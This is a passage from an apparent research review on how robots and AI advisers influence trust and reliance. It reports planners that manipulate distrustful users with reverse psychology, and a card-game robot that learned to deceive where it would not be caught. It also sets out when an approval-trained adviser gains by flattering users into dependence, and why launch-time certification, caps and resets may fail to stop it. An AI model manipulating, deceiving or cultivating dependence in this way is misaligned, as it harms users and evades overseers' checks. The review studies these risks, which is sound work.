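The second kind of user is easy to manipulate. At a trust of 0.2 they do the opposite of the advice 80% of the time, so a robot can get them to wear the gear by telling them not to. They are as controllable as someone with a trust of 0.8. The least useful level of trust is 0.5, where the advice makes no difference, so a planner that optimizes only for the mission will move the person away from 0.5 in whichever direction is quicker. With weights of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure, that direction is down. If both totals stand at 50, a success raises trust to 0.55 and a failure lowers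 it to 0.42, which makes the person 58% likely to do the opposite.

After that, each time the robot gives wrong advice, the person does the opposite, stays safe, and can see that the advice was wrong. Their trust falls further, so they are even more likely to do the opposite the next time.

This does not happen with the disuse user. When this person rejects the robot's advice, they rely on the intelligence report, which is less accurate than the robot's scan, so the robot does better when it is trusted. The result depends on the robot being better informed than the person. When the researchers assumed the opposite, the planner favoured low trust, so that the person would use their own judgement.

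There is little evidence that people treat machines this way. Psychologists have reported reverse psychology between people, but the paper offers no data on its use with robots. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, built the reverse-psychology assumption into a planner and ran it with 45 people, who each searched 100 houses with advice from a drone. The Beta model predicted their trust ratings with a typical error of 0.13. Participants fell into the same three groups, and those with persistently low trust had expected less of automation beforehand. But the study didn't compare the reverse-psychology rule with any other account of what people did when they distrusted the drone.

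### Paying the robot to gain trust

To stop the manipulation, the *Reverse Psychology* simulations add a bonus to the robot's reward whenever its advice turns out to be correct. The bonus at site *k* is 80 ÷ (1 + e^(0.5k)), which is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last. For comparison, facing a threat without gear reduces the reward by 49 points more than facing it with gear. Because the bonus shrinks, the total reward favours honesty early in the mission and mission performance later.

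With the bonus, the robot gives honest advice in most states, even when trust starts a little below 0.5. At the final site it still manipulates a distrustful user, because no later interaction depends on that user's trust. The table shows average mission scores for an accurate robot and a user whose trust starts at 0.33, with final trust in parentheses. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot assumes | User actually follows | Mission reward only | With trust bonus |
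|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 (0.48) | −877 (0.48) |
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 (0.48) | −713 (0.48) |

When the robot correctly models a user as responding to reverse psychology, the bonus for honesty lowers the score by 65 points and only keeps trust roughly where it started. When the robot is wrong and the user ignores bad advice instead, the bonus raises the score, because manipulation was lowering it. For users whose trust starts at 0.67, the bonus barely lowers the score. The loss therefore occurs mainly with users who distrusted the robot to begin with.

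The size of the bonus is a guess, and too large a bonus would bring back the problem of the trust-maximising robot. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, give a way to limit the damage. They pay the robot for the change in trust at each round:

bonus = γ × Φ(new trust) − Φ(old trust),

where Φ is a score for the level of trust and γ is the discount factor. Wan and colleagues rewarded learning about the user with a formula of the same shape. When the bonuses for *N* rounds are added up with discounting, all the intermediate terms cancel and leave γᴺ × Φ(final trust) − Φ(initial trust). The initial term is the same for every policy, so the robot is in effect paid only for the trust it leaves behind. The most it will sacrifice on the task is

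γᴺ × (expected final Φ with the bonus − expected final Φ without it).

For example, if Φ is 20 times the level of trust, there are 15 rounds and γ = 0.9, the robot loses at most 20 × 0.9^15, or about 4 points, of discounted task reward, because trust can differ by at most 1. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, a bonus like this raised trust with little loss in task performance.

The guarantee also caps how much task performance the robot will give up, so the bonus can make it honest only when the loss from honesty is within that cap. If deceiving the user were worth 10 points more than the best honest policy, a robot that gives up at most 4 points would have to go on deceiving.

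### Influence against transparency

In all these missions, the robot and the person have the same goal. But a car that has to merge into an occupied lane needs the other driver to give way, and that driver would rather not. If the two meet every morning and the car always merges politely, the driver learns there is no need to make room.

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, designed a controller for such repeated encounters. It tracks a slowly changing belief φ, which runs from 0 if the driver expects the car to push in to 1 if the driver expects it to yield. A faster variable describes how the driver is currently weighing progress against safety. Trust itself is not in the state. The researchers assume that it comes from predictability, and their planner minimises

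β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

within a strict limit on the risk of collisions and failed merges. The influence cost is low when the driver is unsure what the car will do, and the trust cost is low when the driver is sure. Setting β to 1 gives pure influence, and setting it to 0 gives pure transparency.

Thirty people drove against three versions of the controller in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, for 20 merges each. Drivers gave the transparent version a median trust rating of 5 out of 7, but took advantage of it more and more. They gave way to the pure influence version and rated it 2. The third version switched between the two, using influence when fewer than 60% of recent merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield. It held drivers back about as well as pure influence did, and they rated it 3. The gain in trust over pure influence was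 statistically significant, but 3 is below the middle of the scale, and people found this version as unsettling as pure influence. The switching controller also ran on a real vehicle, which merged in front of a human driver ten times in a row.

Mun and colleagues conclude from their simulations that the car's influence comes from its unpredictability. A predictably assertive version let simulated drivers get as far ahead as the polite one did. However, the researchers had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive after a period of certainty, whatever they were certain about, so this result was almost inevitable. The human study didn't include a predictably assertive car, so it leaves open whether such a car would have influenced people without losing their trust.

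### From robots to conversation

The models rely on people seeing how well the robot did, and Guo and Yang make this a condition for using theirs. The rob tasks here meet that condition, because people can see whether the glass breaks and a search reveals whether the site held a threat. Some advice from a chatbot is just as easy to check, such as the time of the next bus. But a user who asks whether to leave a job may never find out whether the answer was good.

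Suppose we change the Beta model so that the user notices only one error in five and counts the rest as successes. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, the user then sees failures 6% of the time instead of 30%. With weights of 10 for successes and 20 for failures, trust settles at 0.89 instead of 0.54. The same rule that made people too suspicious of a robot now makes them trust the assistant far too much, and a planner rewarded for trust would gain more from hiding errors than from avoiding them.

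In a simulated card game in *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023), a robot advises a teammate whether to challenge an opponent who may be lying about cards played face down. The robot has access to the correct answer. Trained only on the team's results, it learned to deceive distrustful teammates with reverse psychology, though nobody had programmed it to. To get a challenge, it advises against one. The teammate challenges anyway, and the cards show that the advice was bad. To prevent a challenge, it recommends one, and the teammate declines. The cards then stay face down, so they don't expose the bad advice.

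The robot trained on results alone successfully used the first kind of deception, which exposes the bad advice, 3,484 times and the hidden kind 454 times. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for trust that applied when trust was low, the exposed kind fell to 192 and the hidden kind rose to 1,468. They regard this as a good balance between trust and performance, and the total number of successful deceptions did fall by more than half. But the reward also led the robot to deceive where it wouldn't be caught, because trust in the simulation changes only when the cards are turned over. In many conversations, too, the user never finds out whether the advice was bad.

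Language also gives the planner far more to choose from. The table-clearing robot had at most five objects to reach for, and each attempt could end in only three ways, so a few hundred participants were enough to estimate how each outcome affected trust. A chatbot has too many possible utterances to list, so a modeller has to group them into types, such as apologies, compliments and confident claims, and assume that everything within a type has the same effect. Reverse psychology becomes harder, though. When there are only two options, a user who rejects the advice takes the other one, but a user who rejects advice to try the fish soup could order anything else. Users may also doubt whose interests the system serves, which Losey and Sadigh have modelled for robots.

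Instead of dropping bottles, a system that can speak can tell the user that it is unreliable with medication doses, provided it knows this and the user believes it.

The strategy of starting with low-risk tasks carries over most directly to dialogue, but it is also where a single trust score is most likely to mislead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one number may be too crude for a machine with several functions. This did no harm in their experiments, because the robot was as good with the glass as it was with the bottles, where it had earned trust. But a user whose spelling an assistant has corrected for a month without a mistake may not trust it at all on the dose of a medicine, and a model with one trust variable will still predict that the user follows the assistant's advice on the dose.

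## When does it pay an adviser to cultivate reliance?

The table-clearing robot was rewarded for what the team achieved. Developers often train conversational assistants on users' approval instead. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) works out the best strategy for an adviser rewarded this way when its messages also change how much of its advice a person follows.

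Oberman criticizes "boxing", a proposal to make a powerful AI system safe by letting it do nothing but answer questions, with the person free to ignore the answers. He gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows every turn and couldn't reconstruct the route alone. The driver's goals haven't changed and any single instruction is still easy to ignore, but the driver has developed a habit of not overruling the assistant.

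### Reliance as a state

In each round of the model, the adviser sends a message *m*. The person either does what the message directs or does what they would have done anyway. The share of behaviour that follows the advice is ε, and the state of the world *x* moves according to a mixture:

P(next x) = (1 − ε) × T₀(next x | x) + ε × D(next x | x, m).

T₀ gives the probabilities when the person acts alone, and D gives them when the person complies. The adviser has no influence at ε = 0 and effectively acts in the person's place at ε = 1.

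Messages also change ε itself:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance. It is high for messages that flatter the user or encourage dependence, and can be zero for a plain answer. The factor 1 − ε is the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so growth slows as reliance rises. A fraction δ of existing reliance fades each round.

Suppose, for illustration, that η = 0.10, δ = 0.02 and reliance starts at 0.10. These values don't come from an experiment. If the adviser cultivates reliance in every round, it rises to 0.19 after one round, 0.45 after five and 0.63 after ten, and would eventually approach η ÷ (η + δ), or about 0.83. If the adviser stops after the tenth round, reliance takes about 34 rounds to halve and about 91 to return to 0.10.

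ε measures behaviour, so it represents reliance rather than trust. The model has no separate variable for what the person thinks of the adviser. The adviser also knows ε exactly, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with no hidden state. Oberman's recursion deliberately ignores the quality of the advice, because he wants guarantees that hold however good or bad it is. In the Beta model, by contrast, trust responds only to successes and failures.

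### When cultivating pays

To find the best strategy, Oberman reduces the adviser's choice to two messages. It can answer, which builds no reliance, or cultivate, which builds reliance at rate η but is slightly less useful. The reward for a round is the user's approval:

approval = quality of the message + αε.

The cultivating message is *c* points lower in quality than the answer. The term αε is the extra approval that comes from reliance itself. This assumes that someone who already defers to the adviser second-guesses the same answer less and rates it higher. Cultivating therefore gives up *c* points of quality now for a little more approval in every later round.

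One cultivating message raises next round's reliance by η(1 − ε). That increase is worth αη(1 − ε) in the next round and shrinks through fading and discounting after that, so its total value today is

γαη(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − γ(1 − δ)),

where γ is the discount factor. Setting this equal to *c* at ε = 0 gives the patience at which cultivation first breaks even:

γ* = c ÷ (αη + c(1 − δ)).

Solving the same equation for ε gives the level of reliance at which another cultivating message no longer covers its cost:

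ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ(1 − δ)) ÷ (αηγ).

Oberman's theorem uses these two thresholds.

- If γ is at or below γ*, always answering is optimal, and any existing reliance fades at the rate δ.
- If γ is above γ* and reliance doesn't fade, the optimal adviser cultivates while reliance is below ε̂ and answers from then on.
- Whatever the rate of fading, answering is optimal once reliance has reached ε̂.

An adviser that cultivates reliance does so at the start, because an increase in reliance benefits it in every later round. Each further message also adds less than the one before, until the gain no longer covers the cost. Oberman works through a case with α = 1, *c* = η = 0.1, no fading and no initial reliance, in which γ* is 0.5. His formulas give the following results.

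| Discount factor | Cultivating messages | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 21 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 44 | 0.99 |

The reward is the same in every row. The adviser stops flattering on its own, but in the last two rows it stops only when the person follows nearly all of its advice.

Fading can remove the incentive to cultivate reliance. The formula for γ* gives a value below 1 only if αη is greater than *c*δ. With α = 1, *c* = 0.1 and a slower cultivation rate of 0.01, the adviser has no reason to cultivate reliance at any level of patience if a tenth of it fades each round. How fast reliance fades in practice is therefore a central empirical question for this model, and a later section covers it.

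When reliance fades more slowly than that, the fading may lead the adviser to flatter permanently. Oberman has no proof for this case but computed the best policy for four sets of parameters. With η = 0.10, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the adviser cultivates reliance in every round, and reliance approaches two-thirds. In other cases the adviser alternates between letting reliance fall and raising it again.

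### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

Oberman's main example shows how the length of a relationship can change the best strategy. Each round, a person chooses between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy alternative worth 0. Left alone, they always choose the hard task. The answer and the cultivating message both direct them to the easy alternative, so the value they can be sure of is 1 − ε per round. The parameters are α = 1, *c* = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95. Reliance doesn't fade within a session but returns to zero when the session ends.

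A cultivating message in the first round costs 0.1 and raises reliance by 0.01 for the rest of the session. In a session of τ rounds, the return is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(τ−1)) = 0.19 × (1 − 0.95^(τ−1)).

This is 0.097 with fifteen rounds, just under the cost, and 0.102 with sixteen, just over it. The optimal adviser therefore cultivates reliance in sixteen-round sessions but never in fifteen-round ones.

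The change at sixteen rounds is small. Only the first cultivating message gains the adviser more than it loses, because by the second round too little of the session remains, and the person ends up following 1% of the advice. In a thirty-round session, the adviser sends twelve cultivating messages and reliance ends at 0.11. With no session limit, the adviser cultivates for 64 rounds and reliance reaches 0.47. The example shows that a threshold exists and that, beyond it, the harm grows gradually with the length of the relationship.

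The number fifteen also depends heavily on η. If each cultivating message raised reliance by 0.1 instead of 0.01, cultivation would benefit the adviser in a session of only three rounds. Oberman chose these values to make the arithmetic clear, and nobody has measured η for a real compliment.

### What the safeguards limit

Oberman measures a person's power by the value they could still secure if the adviser chose its messages to hurt them as much as possible. He takes this from the republican idea of freedom, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if no one ever does. An adviser that always recommends the valued task does the person no harm, yet the value they could secure in the worst case still falls to 1 − ε, because they would keep following the advice if it turned bad. Any reliance on a good doctor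 would also count as lost power. Oberman's overall index of disempowerment therefore counts the good the adviser actually does in its favour.

Certifying an adviser once, at deployment, can miss reliance that it builds later. Suppose an evaluator confirms that people currently follow little of its advice and that no single message can shift their behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. The second condition always holds. If someone follows 30% of the advice, no message can change the probability of anything they do next by more than 30 percentage points. If reliance rises to 60%, the limit rises to 60 points, and every message still passes. An adviser can even flatter people while recommending exactly what they were about to do, which a test of each message's immediate effect won't detect.

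Oberman proves that such a certificate can't guarantee any useful limit on the loss unless it accounts for how patient the adviser is. For any certified starting level short of full reliance, and any proposed limit short of total loss, some discount factor leads the optimal adviser past the limit. This result restricts what a launch-time check can guarantee, but it doesn't imply that most deployments end badly. The check is also rather weak, because the effect it permits a message to have grows with reliance. If evaluators kept comparing each message's effect with the level certified at launch, messages would start to fail the test as reliance grew, but the test would then be acting as a cap.

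A cap holds ε at or below some level ε̄ throughout the relationship. If the best possible outcome is worth 1 per round, the guarantee the person loses is then at most

ε̄ ÷ (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) appears because the adviser can redirect the person again in each round, and the other because one bad step can spoil every later round. At γ = 0.95, a person can have at most 20 points in total. A cap of 1% limits the loss to 4 points, but a cap of 5% has no effect because it allows a loss of all 20. In practice the loss may be much smaller. In the example with the hard and easy tasks, following 1% of the advice reduces the person's total by at most 0.2 points, because no choice affects later rounds.

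A cap doesn't undo steering that has already happened. Suppose the adviser recommends an irreversible step every round, such as selling the family home, and the person follows 5% of the advice. The chance that they have sold the home passes one half after 14 rounds and is 92% after 50. A cap also leaves the adviser free to cultivate reliance up to the permitted level. And someone outside the relationship has to measure reliance and enforce the cap, which Oberman admits is difficult if the people running the institution use the same advisers.

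The last safeguard is the reset used in the example, which ends the relationship before cultivation has paid for itself. Cultivation pays only if a session is longer than

τ* = 1 + ln ε̂ ÷ ln γ,

with ε̂ calculated for δ = 0. For the example's parameters τ* is about 15.6. The reset takes away the reason to cultivate but doesn't limit reliance. An adviser that cultivated anyway, at η = 0.1, could bring reliance from zero to 0.77 within a fifteen-round session.

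Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but it wipes only the assistant's memory. The driver who can no longer find the way home will still follow the assistant's directions after it has forgotten every previous trip. Oberman's model allows for this by letting reliance restart above zero. If reliance hardly falls and the adviser keeps receiving approval from the same person, it continues to benefit after the reset from the reliance it built earlier. A session limit would still remove the incentive to cultivate reliance if the training reward stopped at the end of each session, because later approval would not be counted.

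The cap limits good influence on users along with bad, and the reset discards the context that makes a long-term assistant helpful.

### When the consumer does the planning

Economists had a similar equation long before chatbots. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a stock of past consumption that grows with use and fades with time. In rounds, it becomes

S(next) = (1 − δ)S + C,

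where *C* is what the person consumes now. A person is potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. The stock has no upper limit, whereas Oberman's ε can't exceed 1.

The models differ mainly in who plans. Becker and Murphy's consumer chooses *C* to maximise their own utility over time, knowing how today's consumption will affect the stock. In Oberman's model the adviser plans, and the person's reliance changes mechanically. Patience, or caring about the future, therefore makes Becker and Murphy's consumers less prone to harmful addiction, because they give more weight to the later harm, but the adviser's patience puts Oberman's user at greater risk. Together the models suggest that the worst pairing is an impatient user and a patient adviser, though neither model contains both.

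Some evidence suggests that people look ahead when they buy habit-forming goods. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* reports that earlier support for Becker and Murphy's predictions about future prices was very fragile, but also finds that people buy fewer cigarettes after legislators announce a tax rise and before it takes effect. Smokers who do this are planning around their habit. Oberman's user can't plan this way, for example by deciding to drive without directions once a week.

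In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the habit stock to viewing records from two short-video datasets, one with 10,000 volunteers. They found that the more people had already watched in a session, the higher the estimated value of watching the next video. This reinforcement was almost absent on a shopping site. The result is suggestive at best, because their measure of a video's value includes the share of it that the person watched, and they used watching time to predict it, so part of the relationship is built into the method. They also set the rate at which the habit fades instead of estimating it.

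### Does flattery cost approval?

Oberman's thresholds depend on *c* being positive. If a dependence-building message doesn't lower approval, γ* is zero and even the most impatient adviser gains from cultivating reliance. If users prefer such messages, the adviser will send them even if it ignores the future.

Evidence on personal advice suggests that an adviser can benefit from cultivating reliance. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Some talked to a version that took their side and others to one that didn't. Compared with the second group, the first rated the responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more certain that they had been in the right and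 less willing to make amends. A companion experiment with written scenarios also found a difference of about 9% in rated quality.

On these figures *c* is negative, and a fifteen-round limit would not stop the flattery because it raises approval in the same round. Oberman's threshold fits other tasks better. A programmer with a bug to fix probably prefers the fix to a compliment, so flattery may well lower approval now and benefit the adviser only if it brings reliance later.

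The other assumption about approval is that reliance itself raises it, at the rate α. Cheng and colleagues studied single conversations, so they couldn't test this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million everyday conversations on Claude.ai for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, make their value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of any one kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. We can't tell from the ratings whether users liked the messages themselves, which would mean a low or negative *c*, or whether dependent users are more generous raters, which would mean a positive α.

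### Reliance that nobody planned

The user in Oberman's recursion makes no choices, but many of the users Sharma and colleagues describe asked to be told what to do, so the adviser hardly needed a strategy to cultivate reliance. These users wanted romantic messages written word for word, apparently sent them unchanged, and came back for the next one. About fifty users said they had sent messages the assistant had drafted or coached, and many of them regretted it.

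A single number for reliance has the same weakness as the single trust score in the table-clearing model, because people can depend on an assistant in one area and not in another. The worrying conversations were concentrated in areas such as relationships and health. Oberman calls the single number a caricature, but he expects his results to hold in any model where reliance grows more slowly as it nears its limit and fades without use. He has proved them only for the single-number version.

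ε also doesn't distinguish people who check advice before they follow it from people who don't. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) keeps solving a problem alone separate from accepting the AI's output unchecked, and lets people learn both from their own experience and from watching their peers. A whole community can then drift into unchecked use without any adviser flattering anyone.

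Skill matters too. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, drop the strategic adviser and track a person's skill θ and the share *p* of tasks they hand to an AI. Delegation rises whenever the AI does better than the person. Skill grows with practice and decays with delegation:

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

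Here θₐ is the AI's skill, Δ sets how fast unused skill decays, and κ sets how quickly people adjust their delegation. The two squared terms are the expected performance losses of the person and the AI, respectively.

The system has two stable outcomes. Either the person becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or they delegate everything and lose the skill. With θₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, a person exactly as skilled as the AI moves towards the first outcome if they start by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and towards the second if they start with more. With better AI, more starting points lead to lost skill. Under constant cultivation, Oberman's recursion brings everyone to the same level of reliance wherever they began, so it can't produce this split. Becker and Murphy's model can produce such a split, and they use the model to explain why few people smoke just a little.

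The mechanism is plausible, although Huang and Vishnoi chose their equations partly for mathematical convenience and real skill is unlikely to fall to zero. It exposes a gap in Oberman's accounting, which always compares the person with what they could do alone at the start. If the driver has lost their sense of direction, bringing ε back to zero doesn't restore it. Oberman acknowledges this and notes that neither a cap nor a reset protects against this loss.

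### A user who thinks about the advice

In Oberman's model, a user who doesn't comply acts as if they hadn't read the message. Real people can also use a message without obeying it. For example, a driver told to turn left may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that this ability can't reduce what a person can guarantee, since they could always disregard the message. His upper limits on the loss therefore still hold, though they may be too pessimistic. He hasn't settled whether such a person's power falls steadily as reliance grows.

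This reassurance assumes that the person uses the information as well as possible. Someone who reasons badly from it could do worse than someone who never read it. A misleading account of the traffic might lead the driver to take a long detour that the assistant never recommended, and a cap on ε wouldn't limit this, because the driver wasn't following the advice. A later section discusses how much these models depend on such errors.

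Oberman also assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, including carrying on as before. Without this assumption, more reliance can reduce the adviser's power. For example, if the adviser can only say "do B" but wants the person to do A, more reliance makes the person more likely to do B. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that can write almost any text, but less so for a device that can give only a few instructions. Neither the rule for when to cultivate reliance nor the formula for the cap depends on it.

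Finally, the model assumes that what the person wants never changes. In the example, they value the hard task throughout, however often they do the easy one. A real adviser might persuade them that the hard task was never worth the effort. Oberman leaves that kind of influence to future work, and his index would still count each easy choice as a loss even after the person came to prefer it.

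## What must be assumed about how long trust and attachment last?

Influencing someone's trust is only worth planning for if the trust lasts. Suppose a compliment raises a user's trust by one point, and each point brings the planner one unit of reward per turn for as long as it survives. If a fraction δ of the gain fades each turn and the discount factor is γ, the compliment brings in

γ ÷ (1 − γ(1 − δ))

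units in total. The time it takes for half the gain to disappear, its half-life, is ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − δ) turns.

| Fades per turn | Half-life | Total return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never halves | 99 |
| 2% | 34 turns | 33 |
| 10% | 6.6 turns | 9.1 |
| 50% | 1 turn | 2.0 |
| Everything | Gone after one turn | 0.99 |

A compliment that costs the planner 5 units is worth making in the top three rows and not in the bottom two.

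If trust resets at the end of each session, a compliment yields no return after that point. In a twenty-turn session where trust does not fade, a compliment on the first turn yields about 17 units and one on the last turn yields nothing. The memory wipe that Oberman considers would not cut off the return, because the user's trust survives it.

### Turns, sessions and months

A decay rate of 2% means little without a unit. For someone who exchanges twenty turns with an assistant every day, 2% per turn gives a half-life of less than two days. At 2% per daily session the half-life is about five weeks, and at 2% per month it is nearly three years. Converting between units requires compounding the decay, so 2% per turn is 33% per twenty-turn session.

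The discount factor also needs a unit. At γ = 0.99 per turn, this user's planner weights a reward one month (600 turns) away at about a quarter of one per cent of an immediate reward, so whether trust lasts that long has almost no effect on its choices. It matters a great deal, however, to a company that judges its product by how many subscribers renew each month.

A model that counts turns must also specify what happens while the user is away. If nothing changes between turns, a user who returns from a month's holiday trusts and relies on the assistant exactly as before. But reliance may fade with disuse, and attachment could either weaken or grow, because missing the system is part of what attachment means. Trust, liking and attachment may each need a different decay rate, and the four-week trials in the next section provide some evidence.

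Models of trust in robots differ widely in how long they assume experience affects trust. In Guo and Yang's Beta model, past experience always keeps its full weight. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) adds an ageing factor that gives older experience less weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the totals of good and bad experience shrink by a tenth before each new experience. One failure after a long run of successes then lowers expected trust from 1 to 0.9. Without ageing, a failure after a hundred successes would lower it only to 0.99.

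*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) fitted a model with two levels of trust to people who chose between light and heavy armour on the advice of a robot that was right only 70% of the time. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the low-risk case, people had a more than 91% chance of moving to high trust, even if their last experience of its advice had been bad. Low trust would therefore last little more than one trial in that situation. Guo, Shi and Yang applied the Beta model to a similar choice of protective gear, so the researchers' choice of equations probably explains much of the difference between lasting one trial and lasting forever.

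### Same score, different past

All these models make the Markov assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that affects the future. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a person's trust in a robot is either high or low. Its next level depends on its current level, the latest experience, the difficulty of the task and the robot's action. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses the same kind of model to study trust repair.

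A model with one trust score has to predict the same reaction from two users with the same score, which can be wrong when their histories differ. Suppose two users both trust an assistant at 0.7. The first reached that level gradually. The second trusted it at 0.9 until it falsely claimed to have sent a job application. Her trust fell to 0.2, and months of reliable work have brought it back to 0.7. When the assistant then forgets a reminder, the first user is unbothered, but the second cancels her subscription.

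Whether people behave like this is hard to tell from trust ratings alone. In an automated-driving study, *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), trust fell sharply when people first noticed the car performing badly, then recovered as it drove reliably. The first failure lowered trust much more than later ones. This difference could be an effect of history, but a Markov model can also produce it, since trust is usually highest before the first failure and Chen and colleagues found that failures lowered trust more when it was high. A test that separates the two explanations would compare people with equal trust scores but different past experiences.

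A review of psychological theories, *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), claims that a single major failure can destroy trust in a machine permanently, whereas an apology and an explanation can repair minor damage. A Markov model can easily represent permanent collapse by including a level of trust from which nobody recovers. It is harder to represent a user whose trust score recovers but who still remembers the failure.

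### Adding the memory to the state

One fix is to add a variable that records past violations. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, model relationships between organisations that both cooperate and compete. Immediate trust responds to recent behaviour, rising at a rate of about 0.10 and falling at about 0.30. The added variable, reputation damage, limits how far trust can recover. In a companion paper, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), this damage fades slowly as long as no new violations occur.

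In a simplified version, the ceiling on trust could be 1 minus the damage. If the user with the missing job application has damage of 0.25, her trust can't rise above 0.75 until the damage fades, while the other user's can reach 1. The model can also make her react more strongly to the next failure. Trust and damage together then satisfy the Markov assumption, even though trust alone doesn't. Pant and Yu checked their model against the history of the Renault-Nissan alliance and matched 49 of 60 points, but their rates for car companies may not suit chatbot users.

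Foo and Renz (2007), in *Experience and Trust*, show that when the Markov assumption fails for one choice of state, a modeller can always restore it by choosing a large enough state, provided that trust depends only on the past. They group two histories together if any further sequence of experiences would lead to the same level of trust after either one, and they treat each group as one state.

The state may have to be very large. If each interaction is graded on a five-point scale, there are about 9.8 million possible histories of ten interactions. If people remember only how many of the last ten received each grade, not the order, the number falls to 1,001. The modeller therefore has to guess what people forget. The planner also has to infer any variable the modeller adds, and the two users in the example may behave identically until the assistant next lets them down.

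### Making the history explicit

Alternatively, a model can let the next step depend on the whole history. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) does this with a dynamic contextual MDP, in which a "context" is something about the user that varies, such as their current interest or whether they are willing to answer a question. The planner observes the context only after acting, and the probability of each context can depend on everything that has happened so far.

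In the general case, a planner would have to learn separate probabilities for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the interaction. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore concentrate on a "logistic" version in which past turns add up. Each context has a score:

score = f(last turn) + α f(turn before) + α² f(turn before that) + …

The function *f* gives the effect of a turn on a context and could represent trust in the system. This function is unknown, so the planner has to learn it. The history discount α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old turns lose their effect. A higher score makes a context more likely.

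Suppose a failure subtracts 2 from the score for "follows the advice". After 100 turns, it subtracts about 0.73 if α is 0.99 and almost nothing if α is 0.9.

The planner doesn't need to store all those turns, because the sum can be updated one step at a time:

new score = α × old score + f(latest turn).

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the best policy can choose actions using only the running scores and the observable state. The running scores can therefore be added to the state in place of the full history, and this larger state stays manageable because the effects of past turns are assumed to add up.

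Under the same assumption, the model predicts the same future for any two users with equal scores for every context, even if their histories differ. The missing job application therefore has no further effect once enough good experiences have cancelled it out. For its effect to last longer, the model would need another running total that fades more slowly, much like Pant and Yu's damage variable.

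The researchers built a planning algorithm called DCZero on these ideas and tested it on simulated film recommendations. Each episode lasted 300 steps, and the simulated users grew either fonder or more tired of the kind of film they had just enjoyed. DCZero outperformed MuZero, the algorithm it extends, by a margin that grew with α. A version of MuZero given the last 30 observations beat DCZero only at α = 0.1, when users forget almost everything within a couple of turns. At α = 0.99, the last 30 turns carry about a quarter of the weight of a 300-turn history.

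The simulated users' starting preferences came from real people's film ratings, but the users then changed according to the rule that DCZero assumes. The experiment shows that an algorithm can exploit long memory of this form, but not whether people's trust has this form.

### Slow changes are hard to learn from

A long-lasting state makes influence more valuable but harder for a learning system to detect. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019) study this problem in recommender systems in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*. They cite experiments in which, over several months, the quality and number of adverts changed people's tendency to click, and more varied YouTube recommendations changed engagement just as slowly. A recommendation policy's effects on the user can last 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

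They illustrate it with two kinds of content. "Chocolate" is appealing now but reduces satisfaction, and "kale" is less appealing but increases it. A running balance *p* determines satisfaction *s*:

p(next) = 0.9p + 1 after kale, or 0.9p − 1 after chocolate

s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.25p)).

Average engagement is 8*s* for chocolate and 2*s* for kale, where *s* is satisfaction. A new user with a balance of zero has a satisfaction of 0.5, so chocolate gets 4 units of engagement and kale gets 1. If the system serves only chocolate, satisfaction falls towards 0.08 and engagement towards 0.6. If it serves only kale, satisfaction rises towards 0.92, but engagement only reaches about 1.8. The best policy serves kale when satisfaction is low, to raise it, and chocolate when satisfaction is high, to get more engagement.

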